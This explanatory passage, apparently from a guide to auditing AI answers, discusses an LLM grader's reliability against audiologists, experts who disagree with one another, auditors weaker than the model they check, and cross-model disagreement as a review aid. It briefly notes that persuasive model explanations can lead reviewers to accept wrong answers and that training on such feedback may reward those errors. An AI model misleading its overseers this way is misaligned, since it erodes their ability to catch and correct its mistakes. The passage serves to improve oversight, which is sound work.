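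A short calculation shows how little the grader's flags reveal about this sample. Its sensitivity was 73% and its false-positive rate was 63%. If p is the true share of answers with a critical error, then

share flagged = 0.73p + 0.63(1 − p) = 0.63 + 0.10p

The grader would flag 63% of answers without a critical error and 73% of answers with one. The sample was chosen to include many cases on which all four models had failed, so the grader probably performed better on the full set than these figures suggest.

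The grader and the audiologists agreed much more closely on the overall error rate. After weighting the sample to represent all 268 answers about test results, Li and colleagues estimated a critical-error rate of 36% from the grader and 28% to 34% from the audiologists. A grader can get the overall rate roughly right while flagging many of the wrong cases, because its false alarms and misses partly cancel out. Such a grader may be good enough for tracking a model's overall performance, but not for an error audit, which depends on reading the right cases.

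In the sample of 80, the grader was at a disadvantage because only the audiologists could see the original test charts. In the sample of 50, the experts and the grader all worked from text alone, and the grader still agreed poorly with the experts.

The experts' agreement is less reliable than a kappa of 0.85 suggests. A third audiologist, who took the rule against invented results literally, graded the same 50 answers and found critical errors in 28, while the first two had each found nine. The first two apparently interpreted the rules the same way. Before judging a grader against experts, a team needs to decide which interpretation the grader should follow and write it down with examples.

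To check whether the questions were answerable, Li and colleagues also had two audiologists interpret the test results in 16 cases chosen because models had failed on them. The same grader found a critical error in one of the audiologists' 32 answers, compared with 52 of the models' 64, so missing information does not explain the models' failures. The models date from August 2025 or earlier, so their error rates are a poor guide to current systems.

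### When the model outperforms the auditor

Error review assumes that the auditor can recognise a wrong answer. This assumption fails more often as models improve. In *TheoPhysEval*, for example, physicists discovered that the mistakes were in their own solutions.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes/no questions and gets 950 right, while the auditor would get 800 right. If their mistakes are unrelated, the auditor's verdicts look like this:

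| | Auditor accepts the answer | Auditor rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right | 760 | 190 |
| Model is wrong | 10 | 40 |

The auditor rejects 230 answers, but only 40 (17%) are wrong. Any pattern among the rejected answers is more likely to reflect gaps in the auditor's knowledge than a weakness in the model. For example, a pharmacist who has never heard of a rare drug interaction might conclude that the model invents interactions.

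Showing the auditor the model's reasoning could reduce the 190 wrongful rejections, but a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer could add to the 10 wrongful acceptances. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) warns that help from AI can lead people to repeat a model's errors. Training the model on these people's feedback may then reward those errors. The paper also cites a study in which reviewers relied on AI more appropriately when they received search results and evidence without the model's verdict.

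Checking an answer is often easier than producing it. A pharmacist who doesn't know about a drug interaction can read the manufacturer's warning. A programmer can test code they couldn't have written, and a physicist can check each step of a long calculation. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* suggests that reviewers will increasingly need evidence, tests and smaller tasks of this kind as models' abilities further exceed their own. These aids help less when a judgement depends on experience, such as whether to restart a frail patient's heart drugs.

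A second model can help decide which answers experts should review. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) tested whether one model could detect another's mistakes. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, a model of the same size from a different family did as well as a much stronger one. On TriviaQA, where models must answer from memory without a list of choices, stronger checkers did better. The auditor should still sample the answers on which the two models agree.

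If the evidence leaves some answers undecided, the audit report can give two error rates, one counting them all as right and the other counting them all as wrong.
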